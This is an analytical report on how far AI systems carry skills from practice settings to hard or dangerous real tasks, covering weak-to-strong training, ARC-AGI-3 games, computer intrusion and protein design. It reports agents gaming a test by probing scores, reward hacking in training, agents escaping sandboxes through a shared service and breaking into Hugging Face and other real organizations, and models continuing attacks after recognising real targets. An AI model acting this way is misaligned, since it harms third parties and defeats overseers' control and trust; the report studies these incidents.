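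The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain at any distance on ARC, a set of school science questions, while Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked as well as hard ones there. Both can be true if training helps little, whether the examples are easy or hard. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, so there was probably less hidden knowledge left to bring out. They used only imitation, which can damage other skills, and some of their groups were small. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, so one question changes the score by almost a percentage point.

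Gains from easy training also fade with distance under a different measure of difficulty. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, rated by human players' results, and saw gains on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, models trained on puzzles below 1300 did no better than untrained ones, and sometimes slightly worse. Easy practice seems to help with slightly harder problems, but not reliably with much harder ones.

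### Claude agents as researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to learn from a weak teacher. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

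The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their answers to the test set. Some kept whichever random starting point scored best. Others changed the answer to a single test question and inferred the true label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks.

They therefore tested two of the methods on new datasets, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and code. The other relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, and it failed on code, where those guesses were much worse. This fits the view that the methods bring out what a student already knows.

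Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, with an original PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. It added half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they measured the model's initial preferences badly, and richer ways of measuring them might work better. The agents had worked on small models, and very little of what they found carried over to the large one.

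### Short hops

If gains fade with distance, developers could avoid long distances, as Christiano suggested in an online discussion with Ngo. He agreed with MIRI that a model's good behaviour is unlikely to survive an unlimited increase in ability without becoming distorted at some point. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter and then helps to train the next one.

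Burns and colleagues tried a version of this, with two models between the smallest and the largest in size. Each learned from the one before and then labelled fresh data for the next. This clearly improved the PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with reward modelling. They point out that chess was the only task where a wider size gap had lowered the PGR. Intermediate models help when a wide size gap is the problem, and reward modelling went badly even when the gap was small.

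These experiments measured accuracy, whereas Christiano was concerned with whether a model stays helpful. Suppose each hop keeps that property with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Ten hops then keep it with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The hops are worth taking only if a single leap of the same total length would succeed less than 60 per cent of the time. Each hop would need a success rate of about 99.5 per cent for a chain of ten to succeed 95 per cent of the time.

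The result changes if somebody checks the new model after every hop. Say that the check catches a share c of the failures, never rejects a good model, and sends developers back to repeat the hop whenever it finds a fault. A model that passes then has the property with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 · (1 − c))

Even a mediocre check between hops helps a great deal. Ten hops succeed with probability 0.77 if the check catches half of all failures, and 0.95 if it catches 90% of them.

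Independence between hops is a strong assumption, and without it the overall risk can be lower or higher. If there is a 95 per cent chance that a training method works at every hop, and otherwise it fails at the first, ten hops are as safe as one. But if a bad method fails in the same way each time, repeating the hop won't fix it, and a model that has lost the property unnoticed may be the one that checks its successor.

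Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how much people could catch by examining a model. Ngo expected people to study the most powerful systems far more thoroughly than any single training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines working on them for years. That would raise c if developers wait for the results before taking the next hop. Christiano replied that bad generalization could still look good over long periods. A model that has learned to do whatever earns high ratings may behave just like one that follows instructions, in which case c is close to zero.

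## Learning unfamiliar games from few attempts

Developers would have less need for proxy environments if an AI system could learn a task from a few attempts at the task itself. A laboratory that can run thirty experiments but not a million could then use the real experiments as practice. Games are convenient for measuring this ability because researchers can count every move and compare the total with a person's.

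### Two hours of Atari

In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned a set of old Atari games from about two hours of play each. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which scored higher but needed far more practice: 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that replayed past frames. Both programs learn to predict what a game will do next and search the predicted futures for a good move. MuZero learned to predict from only a few numbers per step, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compared its prediction with a compressed version of the next screen, which contained at least a few hundred numbers, so it had much more to learn from in each step.

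Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the result that November as part of a longer argument about whether AI advances in jumps. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view that progress is fairly smooth wherever many people are working on a problem. He asked how much more practice the earlier programs would have needed to do as well, and passed on an estimate of about four times as much. Christiano suspected the true factor was higher, but he was not very surprised, because few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play and the new program mostly combined two known methods. He added that the benchmark had nothing to do with how people learn such games quickly.

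Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement matters for tasks that allow few attempts, because a jump in sample efficiency could suddenly make one of these tasks learnable. Yudkowsky thought such a jump could come from a neglected area of research, while Christiano expected heavy investment to remove most surprises of this kind well before AI transformed the economy. EfficientZero did not come close to making a dangerous task learnable. It learned each game from scratch, and two hours of Atari is long enough to lose dozens of times.

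### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a more demanding test in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games that a player meets for the first time during the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

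Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that someone could solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

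The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level, let h be roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and a the number the AI agent used. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. This is the formula in the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, although its text also gives 115 per cent as the maximum. Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns only a quarter of the credit.

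Later levels count for more, since level 2 has twice the weight of level 1 and level 5 has five times the weight. Take an invented game with five levels, of which the agent completes four:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.15 (capped from 1.44) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
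| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.05 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 5.05/15, or 33.7 per cent. The score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, but that is 10/15 here, so the cap doesn't change the result. The benchmark score is the average over all games. An agent that completes many levels slowly can therefore still get a low score.

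The test counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves. The test therefore suits tasks where each attempt takes a lot of resources and computation takes relatively few.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

When the benchmark came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent according to figures revised in April. This score and the later records come from 55 games that the foundation keeps off the public internet. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

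A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained in July that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI made the same two changes.

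The popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent mixes the two harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness alone, the increase is still very large, from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The foundation had good reason to distrust such harnesses, because one built by researchers who had seen three of the public games raised Opus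 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left its score at 0 on another game.

Using the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after AI could finish the games. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses. If each attempt at a real task costs $100,000, saving one attempt would more than cover the cost of the whole run.

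Astra kept precise notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs that modelled the game, searched for solutions in them and checked their predictions against what happened. In effect, it built its own simulator from a few real moves and practised in it. An engineer with an expensive machine would like to do the same, but it is much easier when the rules are fixed and a screen shows nearly everything that matters.

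The rise from 0.5 per cent probably exaggerates how much better models became at working out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level where people averaged 47. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and text could not reproduce some of the spatial puzzles. Even so, part of the models' trouble in March seems to have been reading grids rather than learning from experience.

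ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it acknowledges that they lack the real world's complexity and open-endedness. Companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a general index of AI ability according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Astra already scores 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so a newer model that learns faster could score only slightly higher.

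### Practice on similar games

Astra's score would be weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games from few attempts if it had already practised on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes that models had practised in this way for its earlier benchmarks, in which a player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of examples.

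The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games unlike the 25 public ones. This should prevent a model from succeeding by remembering the public games, but a developer could still generate many other small grid games for practice. There is also plenty of material to imitate. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 human playthroughs, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* counted more than a million games played. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results does not address whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

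If OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, Astra learned unfamiliar games with very little help from related practice, which would be strong evidence of generalization far from its training. If OpenAI did, Astra practised working out hidden rules in cheap games and then used that skill in games it had never seen, needing few actions in each. That would still be interesting as a case of transfer from a proxy environment, and the hidden games would be a reasonable test of that transfer.

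The transfer distance would be short, though, because the practice and test games would share the same grid, controls and kind of rule. Such a result would be weak evidence that a model could learn a new branch of chemistry from thirty experiments. The best way to separate the two explanations would be to train a copy of Astra without any grid games and compare it with the original. Success in quite different games would also help. OpenAI mentions that Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the game is a sequel to one that people had written a lot about.

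### How much one attempt can teach

A pass/fail attempt gives at most one bit, and less the more predictable its result. If the chance of success is p, the average is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

With a success rate of 1 per cent, this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per episode. A million episodes then give at most about 81,000 bits, compared with about 21 bits if the success rate is one in a million. A learner that almost always fails therefore gets very little information from a pass/fail reward.

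Yudkowsky says in point 1 that each bit of evidence can at most halve the weight of the remaining hypotheses, but he thinks this ceiling on learning is very high. In its edition, MIRI uses this point to argue that systems much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need.

An experiment can also yield more information than whether it succeeded. Suppose an instrument records 1,000 quantities in one experiment, each to one of 256 levels. The record holds up to 8,000 bits, so ten such experiments could contain about as much information as a million pass/fail episodes with a success rate of 1 per cent. The useful amount will be smaller, because neighbouring sensors often give similar readings and many readings are unrelated to why a device failed. Even so, one failure recorded in detail can be as useful as thousands recorded only as failures.

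ARC-AGI-3 players benefit from the same effect. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, so someone who learned only from wins and losses might play thousands of times before seeing a win. But each screen has 4,096 cells with 16 possible colours each, so it can carry up to 16,384 bits. Most of those bits are predictable, but a player can often see what a key does after pressing it once.

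The philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of accounting to language models in 2025. During pretraining, a model can check its prediction against the correct answer at every token. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Ord estimated that RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. Longer tasks widen the gap because the model uses more computation for each reward. If this is right, developers cannot simply extend the training that worked for short mathematics problems to projects that take months.

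The estimate doesn't account for how useful the information is. Much of what a model could learn from the next token, such as the name of a minor character in a novel, is useless for a given task, whereas a reward is directly tied to success. Small amounts of RL can have large effects when they bring out existing abilities, as the gains from a thousand chat requests suggest. Developers can also reward separate steps, or train a model to predict what it will observe, as in EfficientZero. Ord's argument is strongest when a model has to learn something really new from a reward that arrives only at the end.

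Chance raises the number of attempts in a way that most games hide. In ARC-AGI-3 the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one trial can settle a question. Now suppose that a chemist wants to know whether a new procedure works 60 per cent of the time or 50, and at first considers both equally likely. If the true rate is 60 per cent, each pass/fail trial supplies on average only

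1 − H(0.6) ≈ 0.029 bits

of evidence for it. Odds of 100 to 1 require log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which takes about 230 trials. No amount of intelligence can get this evidence out of five passes and failures, though a better instrument or a theory of the reaction might make the trials unnecessary.

### Whether people still generalize better

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every standard trick, while the other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought that current models are like a more extreme version of the first student.

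Defenders of the models reply that people do not start from nothing either. Evolution has prepared human brains for seeing and moving, and an adult trying a new game has decades of experience. Sutskever answered that evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, yet people learn those reliably too, which suggests that they have a better way of learning and not just a better start. This is a good reason to doubt that inherited knowledge explains the whole gap, but it doesn't address the experience a person acquires between birth and the first programming lesson.

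The ARC Prize Foundation agreed with Sutskever in its March paper, arguing that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and exact feedback on whether they are right, while human reasoning has no such restriction. The September scores count against this as a general claim, because Astra learned games without instructions in fewer actions than most people need. Other evidence still favours people. In *Learn2Play Bench*, for example, the three best human players recovered from poor episodes more often than the AI agents did. Leading models probably now match or beat people at working out short games with fixed rules, but Sutskever may still be right about large subjects that take months to learn.

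One reason to expect this split is that models learn in two ways. Astra's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, presumably stayed the same while it played, so whatever it learned about a game was in its notes and reasoning. This explains why a harness that discarded the reasoning hurt performance so much. This kind of learning is fast and can use every detail on the screen, but it lasts only as long as the text does, so the next game starts without it. Changing the weights produces lasting learning but usually takes many examples, and Ord's calculation applies in full to learning of this kind.

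People appear to combine the two, since someone who spends a year in a laboratory gradually comes to see and think differently there. A model with fixed weights would have to record what it learned that year in notes. Summaries kept Astra from forgetting what it had learned in games that people finish in minutes. But a year of experiments would fill its context many times over, and each summary would have to leave out details before anyone knew which would matter.

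## Computer intrusion: from practice networks to real ones

Computer intrusion is the closest existing case to the problem Yudkowsky posed. An agent that attacks a copy of a program can see within seconds whether the attack worked, restore the copy and try again, so it can run more experiments in an afternoon than a chemist can in a year. The skill is also dangerous, unlike turning a cube or playing a grid game, and in 2026 AI agents used it against real companies.

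### Puzzles and known flaws

The most common stand-in for a real attack is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the flag immediately, so the challenge offers a verifiable reward. The UK government's AI Security Institute sorts its challenges by the skill they require. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level challenges.

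Other tests use flaws from real software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a collection of 898 since-repaired flaws in widely used programs. The model receives a version of the program that still has the flaw and must write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the program should forbid. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags through flaws other than the intended ones. ExploitGym does not count these, because a second model judges which flaw the exploit used, but a simple check of the flag would have rewarded them.

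These are tests, and a high score doesn't show whether the model had trained on thousands of security puzzles or none.

### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, the proxy environment was mostly ordinary programming work, and the security puzzles only measured the result. Small open models' gains from code transferred unevenly to other subjects, but intrusion is much closer to programming than conversation or medicine is.

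The word "explicitly" still allows for indirect training. Programmers spend much of their time finding and fixing bugs, and some bugs let attackers in, so a model could get a good deal of relevant practice without a single task labelled as security. Outsiders also cannot inspect Anthropic's training to check its description. To measure the transfer, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos Preview with a copy that had no practice in programming.

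Anthropic did publish a comparison between two generations of its models. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. That is a very large improvement, but the two models presumably differ in much besides their practice at programming. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Whatever the match implies about the danger, it fits Anthropic's account of where the skill came from. Two companies seem more likely to reach the same level within months of each other if the skill comes with general progress, although both could also have trained for it.

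Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. However, a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The useful skill therefore existed for a while without the dangerous one, before the next model had both. Anthropic says it had not set out to make that model better at exploiting flaws.

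Memory could also explain the results, since many descriptions of old flaws are online. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview search current software for flaws that nobody had reported. It found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Expert reviewers checked 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89 per cent of them. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check most of the claims.

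Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tried another way to rule out the possibility that models were remembering known attacks. They tested models on twelve attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model that managed all twelve in simulation. It can't have remembered these particular flaws, though it may have known many similar ones.

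### Thirty-two steps through a company network

To take over a company's network, an intruder has to link many such skills together. The AI Security Institute built a simulated network, called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its seven attempts that did not finish must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the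 earlier version had got stuck.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the difference between three successes and six could be chance. A small improvement per step would also be enough to produce it, as with the robot hand's long scrambles. If all steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per step would only have to rise from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent.

The simulated networks are easier than most real ones. The institute gives the model its first foothold inside the network, which a real intruder would have to win. The networks are small, no defenders watch them, and they lack the software that companies use to detect and block attacks. The model also pays no penalty for an action that would set off an alarm. Suppose that each step on a defended network had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack. An intruder that never made a mistake would then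 finish with a probability of only

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

Practice gives a model no incentive to avoid alarms if setting them off carries no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. The Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Part of the answer came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet the agents rarely gave up on those. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they began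 leaving one another messages on a shared software service and found a way to reach the internet through it.

They looked there for the answers to their test. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing them. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, using passwords that users had accidentally made public and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software.

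According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took passwords for internal systems, some private data and four private collections of code. They went from running their first commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack. Many other attempts failed, and a change that one agent proposed to Hugging Face's code never reached the company's products.

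The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the correct flag, but they had read online that ExploitGym also checks which flaw an exploit used, and they kept attacking Hugging Face hoping to pass it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had explored its options fairly cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

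OpenAI concluded that AI agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments", meaning well-protected systems in real use. The institute's tests could not show this because its networks were undefended. However, "hardened" is OpenAI's own description, and one technology company's defences are a poor guide to those of a bank or a power station. The agents' success also depended on there being many of them. Agents in separate test runs shared what they found, so a password or flaw discovered by one was soon available to the rest.

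### What the agents had practised

OpenAI also went back through its training records to find where the behaviour had begun. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time from there.

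Neither task was about security, but training rewarded the agents for getting around a barrier, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and thinks this may have made the model more inclined to act similarly in July. The agents' habit of exchanging messages probably developed in the same way, from training in which OpenAI had given them a tool for working together.

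If OpenAI is right, ordinary office and programming tasks served as a proxy environment for intrusion without anyone intending it. The evidence is a rising trend in one run followed by an incident, and it includes no comparison with a model that never had those tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the training in May and June is therefore OpenAI's own.

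Some of the July behaviour also involved less transfer than it appears to. The research model had trained in May and June, when agents were already using the same shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and blocked the routes it knew of, so the agents had to find new ones. But they had practised on nearly the same target. Breaking into Hugging Face's servers is better evidence of transfer, since those systems were not part of any exercise.

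### Three organizations that Anthropic's models breached

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises with a fictional target. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

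Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the program, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's passwords to get further in. An internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

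Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, so neither model kept to the limits that should apply outside an exercise. The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of its test set-up than of the models' values, and cautioned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

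These incidents are in one way clearer evidence of transfer than the Hugging Face intrusion. For most of each run the model was doing the exercise. It used the methods it would have used on a simulated target, and they worked on a real one without adjustment. But the methods were basic and exploited weak passwords and similar lapses, and nothing in the incidents suggests that the models could have beaten a careful defender. Some real networks seem to be not much better guarded than the institute's simulated ones, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

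We also can't calculate a success rate from the six runs, because Anthropic did not publish how many runs attacked a real system and failed. An intruder that can search thousands of targets needs only one to be weak. But someone who has to build a particular machine, or disable every GPU in the world, can't choose an easier target in the same way.

### Why software is a favourable case

The 2026 incidents show that AI systems can apply skills from cheap, contained settings to dangerous tasks and do real damage. They are much weaker evidence that the same would happen in nanotechnology, because intrusion has several advantages that building a molecular factory lacks.

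Most importantly, the target runs the same software as the practice environment. A web browser on a test machine is the same program that runs on millions of other computers, so a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them. In the earlier bound on simulator errors, e is therefore zero for the program itself. Simulations of large molecular structures, by contrast, are only approximate. Everything around the program still differs, including its settings, the other software on the network and the people watching it.

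An exact copy also helps because, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out, a real attack may allow only one attempt, so reliable exploits are valuable. For one browser flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that succeeded almost every time, whereas the published ones had depended partly on luck. An attacker can rehearse on the copy until failure is rare before approaching the real target, but the designers of the first molecular factory would have no copy to rehearse on.

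Feedback on software is nearly instant and often very reliable. Standard tools detect certain kinds of flaw automatically, and when Anthropic used them to check what Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 reports the company sent were real. ExploitBench, another test that Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe, checks 16 separate abilities on the way to a complete exploit, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got. In nanotechnology, only simulations give quick feedback. A laboratory may need weeks to make a structure and find out whether it has the right shape, and the result may not show what went wrong.

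Attempts also cost little. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. If each run had only a 1 per cent chance of finding something useful, 300 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of at least one success, for less than $6,000. Attempts on a live network are harder to repeat, since a defender who notices one can block the next. Failed attempts at molecular machinery would be expensive and could be dangerous.

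Finally, pretraining text describes the target task. Researchers have published decades of accounts of real flaws, attacks and repairs, often with the code, and a model can combine these in new ways. One of ExploitBench's creators had privately discussed the plan behind Mythos Preview's browser exploit and dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public description of the plan, but the exploit was still a new combination in a field with thousands of worked examples. For nanotechnology, a model can read proposals such as Drexler's *Nanosystems*, but there are no accounts of a factory that worked or of how one failed.

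## Biology: from data and exams to the laboratory

Living cells contain working molecular machines. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and cells use them to copy DNA, carry cargo and fight infection. Biologists have measured the shapes of many proteins, so a model can learn from real ones before it proposes new ones. Laboratories can then make the new proteins and test whether they work as the model predicted.

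### Proteins designed on a computer

Much recent work concerns binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen spot on another molecule, the target. Antibodies are natural binders. Developers train a model on known structures, including pairs of proteins stuck together. A typical model starts with a random cloud of atoms next to the target and moves them in many small steps towards an arrangement like those it was trained on. It also produces an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes how software then checks the designs, reworks some of them and ranks them to select a small, varied set. Laboratory staff then produce those proteins and measure whether they bind.

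Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a test of this kind on 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. The company's model, Chai-2, had a hit rate of 16 per cent, so about one design in six bound its target. Chai Discovery puts the hit rate of earlier techniques below 0.1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 designs at a hit rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 18 at a hit rate of 16 per cent.

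That calculation assumes that all targets are equally easy, and they are not. If every design had the same 16 per cent chance, the share of targets with at least one hit among 20 designs would be

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

Only about half the targets had a binder. The hit rate among those targets must therefore have been roughly a third, and on the others it may be close to zero. For a new target, a batch of 20 has about an even chance of containing a binder, and if the first batch fails, a second may well fail too.

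The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, had no structure of an antibody bound to any of the 52 targets, but it could still contain a target on its own or a close relative of it. Researchers tested BoltzGen, an MIT model, more strictly on nine proteins. According to Tamarind Bio's *BoltzGen*, each shared less than 30 per cent of its amino acid sequence with any protein whose structure in a bound state was known. The researchers tested 15 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) per target and found strong binders for six of the nine. Tamarind Bio sells access to such models, and nine targets is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain as copying from known structures.

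The strength of a binder is usually given as a concentration, K. If C is the concentration of the free binder, the share of target molecules that have a binder attached is

C / (C + K)

so a lower K means a stronger grip. One of the best BoltzGen nanobodies had a K of 7.8 nanomolar. At that concentration it would occupy half of its target, and at ten times that concentration 91 per cent.

Other hit rates are higher, though they come from different tasks. *Latent-X* (2025) reports testing 30 to 100 ring-shaped peptides (short chains of amino acids) per benchmark target, with more than 90 per cent binding in each case. Benchmark targets tend to be well studied, so they are probably closer to the training data than BoltzGen's nine. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* covers the most targets and found binders for 115 of 127. However, when the researchers tested designs against all the targets, every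 target also bound designs meant for others. A drug that binds to the wrong proteins can do harm, and training a model only to produce binders does not penalise this.

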